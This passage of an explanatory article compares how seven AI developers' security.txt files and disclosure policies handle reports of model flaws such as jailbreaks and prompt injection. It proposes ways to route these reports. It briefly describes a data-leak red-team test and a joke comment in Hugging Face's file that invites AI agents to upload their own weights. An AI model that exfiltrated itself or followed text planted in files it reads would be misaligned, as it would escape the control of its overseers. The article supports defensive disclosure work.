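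Many of the policies mention jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as an email.

| Developer | Date of copy | Where the file leads | Problem in the file | Reports of model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 June 2026 | HackerOne form | Canonical omits the www address that delivered it | Invites reports on Claude's safety |
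| OpenAI | 2025 | Bugcrowd, then email | No Expires line | Not for a bounty, separate form for harmful content |
| Google (google.es) | 24 June 2026 | Web page, then email | Expires in 2030 | Some prompt attacks, but not jailbreaks |
| Meta | Probably October 2024 | Web page | Expires in the wrong format | AI flaws, if reproducible |
| Microsoft (listing) | July 2026 or later | Web form | None in the listed fields | AI vulnerabilities, with their own severity scale |
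| xAI | 12 February 2026 | Email | Sentences without a # sign | Separate email address |
| Hugging Face | 10 September 2026 | Email | No "mailto:", expires in 2030 | AI vulnerabilities, including new kinds |

Four of the seven files (OpenAI's, Meta's, xAI's and Hugging Face's) broke a mandatory rule of RFC 9116 when they were copied, though the companies may have corrected them since. Google's distant expiry date goes against only a recommendation, and Meta's expiry date uses the format of an older draft.

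In February 2026, OpenAI's server at cdn.openai.com was also still delivering an older signed file, which had expired in January 2024 and listed a different URL in its Canonical line. A careful reporter would reject the file on both grounds, but its email address matches the one in OpenAI's 2025 file.

xAI's is the only one of the seven with a separate address for model behaviour. Its Contact line gives vulnerabilities@x.ai, and further down, an ordinary sentence directs people with jailbreaks or prompt injections to safety@x.ai. A person reading the file would find the right team, but a program would see only the first address. The file also asks people not to write to security@x.ai, so anyone who guesses that address may wait longer for a reply.

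OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content is harder to find because neither the company's security.txt file nor its help page on reporting vulnerabilities lists it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or didn't know which one applied to a particular flaw.

### Hugging Face's note to AI agents

Hugging Face's file has two familiar faults: a bare email address under Contact and a distant expiry date, 1 July 2030. Piao and colleagues count Hugging Face among the nine companies that most actively support AI vulnerability reports, but the file has no Policy line and does not mention this support.

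The file ends with a comment addressed to AI agents. It suggests that any agent told to find vulnerabilities on the site try for a high score on CyberGym instead, a benchmark of AI systems' hacking skills that is available on GitHub. It also invites the agent to upload its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to Hugging Face. The joke probably refers to an AI-driven break-in that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes, which involved tens of thousands of automated actions.

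A program that reads only the fields in a security.txt file skips any comments. An AI agent that reads the whole file as text will see them, but a comment is unlikely to stop an agent that somebody has set up to attack the site. Comments could be more useful for agents that look for flaws in good faith. For example, a site's owner could use one to ask them to reproduce a flaw before reporting it. Whoever runs such an agent should still treat the text as untrusted, because an attacker who takes over a website can add instructions to the file.

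### Which flaws the policies cover

The seven companies in the table are better prepared than most of the industry. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of their 264 companies, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI. The researchers counted bounty programmes, policies and plain email addresses as well as security.txt files, so the 64% of all companies with a channel can't be compared with the roughly 1% of websites that have a security.txt file.

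The policies that mention AI differ widely in what they accept. This table gives the number of times Piao and colleagues found each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data or functions | 17 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
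| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept reports of flaws with a familiar security consequence, such as a prompt injection that lets one customer read another's files, even if the attacker used English sentences instead of code. When companies exclude a flaw, they usually argue that the model is behaving as expected or that nobody has demonstrated any harm. Google, for example, rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session.

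That argument is reasonable for a bounty programme, which has to decide what to pay for, but it is a weaker reason to have no channel at all. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. The 41% figure may be too high because the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, but the gap is large.

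A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The maker of Cursor, an AI programming tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI. But the reporter couldn't have known in advance that the company would accept the report.

### How an AI flaw differs from a vulnerability

A security vulnerability threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw more broadly, as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The paper proposes that developers state that intent and scope in a model card, a document describing a model's purpose and limitations.

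This definition gives both sides something to check a report against, but developers who promise little can have fewer reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrast the detailed card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for an early Mistral model meant for other companies to adapt. The same offensive answer could be a reportable flaw in Llama 2 but not in the Mistral model. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting behaviour that violates an implicit policy, though people can then disagree about what the policy was.

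**Many companies may run the same model.** AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has a record dated 20 February 2026 of a test that looked for ways to make Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 leak data. Moonshot AI developed the model, but Together AI, which offers models to its own customers, ran the tested copy. Together AI could filter the model's output on its own service, while Moonshot AI could correct the model for later users everywhere.

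A reporter can reach only one of these companies, Together AI, through a security.txt file. The copy of the file at api.together.ai links to HackerOne for reports, but its Policy line links to a privacy page, and its Canonical line lists only the company's www address. A reporter can't tell from the file whether Together AI accepts reports of flaws in other developers' models. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using someone else's model either forward such reports or name the model and link to its developer's policy.

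**The flaw may appear only in some runs.** In the AVID record, the model passed 184 of 256 attempts and failed 72, or 28%. The attempts may not all have used the same prompt, but suppose that one prompt fails at that rate. An employee who tries it once has a 72% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. With ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

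$$1-\left(\frac{184}{256}\right)^{10} \approx 0.96$$

If a prompt triggers a flaw in only one of every 100 runs, an employee trying to reproduce it needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The flaw report therefore has to state how many times the reporter tried the prompt and how often the model failed. It also has to give the exact model version, the settings and how the reporter accessed the model, because the same model can behave differently on a website and through an API. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

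A flaw can be important even if it rarely causes a failure. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so one missed email is hardly worth reporting, but a reliable way to get any message past the filter is worth reporting. For other systems, a single failure may be unacceptable. Meta excludes AI flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which saves work but could exclude a rare and dangerous answer.

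**A flaw in a model may have no single fix.** The developer may have to retrain the model, add a filter or change what it recommends the model for. OpenAI gave this as a reason for excluding such flaws from its bounty programme, saying they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Reporting them privately can still help. The researchers who developed the "divergence attack", which made ChatGPT reproduce some of its training data, gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing, according to Cattell and colleagues.

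**The flaw may concern bias, safety or privacy.** A few dozen outputs can make a model look biased if the reporter happened to pick unusual ones, and the developer may be the only one with enough data to check. Evidence of some safety flaws is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, nobody should email them. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on this.

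| Difficulty | What a security.txt file can do | What else the report needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies run the model | Lead to one of them | A coordinator who can tell the others |
| Failures in only some runs | Lead to a form | Fields for version, settings and number of attempts |
| No single fix | Link to a policy | A policy on possible responses and on publication |
| Dispute over bias or safety | Link to a policy | A definition of a flaw and someone to settle disputes |
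| Illegal material | Carry a warning in a comment | A form that warns before any upload and names the right authority |

### Proposals for handling the reports

Cattell and colleagues proposed a full process for handling flaw reports in 2024. The reporter submits the model's inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The developer first checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether the behaviour falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may see confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter. Once the developer accepts a flaw, software stores the examples and tests later versions of the model for the flaw, since retraining can bring old flaws back.

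The panel is the most contentious part, because a developer would have to let outsiders overrule its decisions. Organisers tried one at the DEF CON 32 security conference, where participants received model cards and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider this proof that the process is feasible at scale. The trial is good evidence that outsiders can write usable reports and that a panel can judge them, but a company that agrees to a panel for one event might not accept its rulings all year.

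Other proposals deal with the number of recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres that label each report and pass it on to subscribers. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues built a form that does some of this. They surveyed reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and databases, and found forms with as few as 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, and as many as 53, at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. A researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms, and the companies rarely passed reports to each other. The new form accepts every kind of flaw, following an earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

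Reporters using FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine the remaining questions, of which only six are mandatory. The reporter can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or choose from recipients that the software suggests based on the model and the type of flaw.

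A FLARE-AI report is machine-readable, so a developer's software can extract the model's name and the type of flaw without anyone retyping them. This complements security.txt, which makes the contact machine-readable but lets the reporter decide how to write the report. FLARE-AI could also use security.txt files to find contacts for developers missing from its list.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions using real flaws, which led them to clarify terms and add "unknown" as an answer. They haven't yet measured whether people report more flaws or developers fix them sooner. If a report sent to many recipients is wrong, each of them has to find that out separately, and security teams already struggle with AI-written junk.

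### An example file with two kinds of report

Suppose Example AI, a fictional developer, has one team for security and another for model behaviour. It could invent a field for the second team:

```
Contact: mailto:security@example.org
Model-Behaviour: mailto:model-reports@example.org
Expires: 2027-11-30T00:00:00Z
Policy: https://example.org/report-a-flaw
Canonical: https://example.org/.well-known/security.txt
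```

The file is valid despite the unregistered field. Under the rules that Foudil and Shafranovich set, a standard parser (the program that splits the file into names and values) gives this result:

| Line | What the parser does |
|---|---|
| Contact | Stores security@example.org as the contact |
| Model-Behaviour | Ignores it |
| Expires | Stores the date |
| Policy | Stores the link |
| Canonical | Compares it with the address of the file |

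The field helps only people, who would read the file and choose the right address for a report about a biased answer. A program would send that report to the security team.

Example AI could instead write two Contact lines, each under a comment explaining its purpose, but this would work worse than the invented field when software reads the file. Software would skip the comments and treat the addresses as first and second choices for the same reports. If the security mailbox rejected a message, a program might send details of an unfixed vulnerability to the model team.

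Registering the field with IANA would give it a fixed name and meaning, but existing programs would still ignore it until somebody updated them. The experts who review applications must also consider whether a field makes sense within accepted vulnerability disclosure processes. A contact field for reporting prompt injections would probably pass that test more easily than one for reporting political bias.

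The simplest solution is to explain the difference on the page under Policy, which is where Foudil and Shafranovich recommend describing the scope:

```
# To report unsafe or biased model behaviour, see the Policy page.
Contact: mailto:security@example.org
Expires: 2027-11-30T00:00:00Z
Policy: https://example.org/report-a-flaw
Canonical: https://example.org/.well-known/security.txt
```

The page could then direct people like this:

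| What you found | What to do |
|---|---|
| A way into other people's data, accounts or our systems, including by prompt injection | Write to security@example.org |
| Dangerous, biased or private information in a model's answers | Use the model behaviour form |
| A flaw that fits both descriptions, or neither | Write to security@example.org, and we will forward it |
| Sexual images of children | Don't send us the images, contact the authority named here |

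A parser still finds only one contact, but it is the right one for vulnerabilities, and a person can follow the link to find the others. The policy page can also explain which models it covers, what evidence to include and whether the company pays. Example AI can change any of this without touching the security.txt file. However, a program can't reliably read the page, although an AI agent probably could. Any program that automatically sends reports about model behaviour would need to get the form's address elsewhere.

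### One channel or two

The best reason to use security.txt for AI flaws is its fixed address, since researchers who find these flaws often don't know whom to tell. Many AI flaws are also security vulnerabilities, and companies often treat them alike. Piao and colleagues found AI rewards for 33 public bounty programmes, 20 of which paid for AI flaws on the same scale as for other vulnerabilities. Meta lists its assistant, Meta AI, alongside WhatsApp and Instagram among the products its bounty programme covers.

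However, security.txt mainly helps people with a security background and software that already looks for the file. Someone who studies bias may never have heard of it, and the name suggests that it is about security rather than bias. An ordinary user is even less likely to look for it. A link next to the model's answer would reach far more of these people and could automatically attach the conversation and the model version.

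A separate channel also lets a developer ask different questions and send the reports to people who understand models. A security engineer can fix a broken login check but may not know what to do about a model that gives worse medical advice in Spanish. The separate channel also keeps complaints about wrong answers out of the security team's queue, where they could bury an urgent report.

Reporters have to choose a channel before anyone has assessed the flaw. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and this confuses people. For example, xAI's file lists prompt injection as a model safety issue, while other companies often accept it as a security vulnerability. A reporter who chooses wrongly may be told that the flaw is out of scope, and may not try again.

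A developer with separate security and model teams doesn't need reporters to choose the right one. It can publish both contacts on one policy page, link to that page from the security.txt file and the product, and have each team forward reports that belong to the other. Forwarding matters more than the page's layout. The developer can test it by sending a harmless model report to the security address and checking whether the model team receives it.
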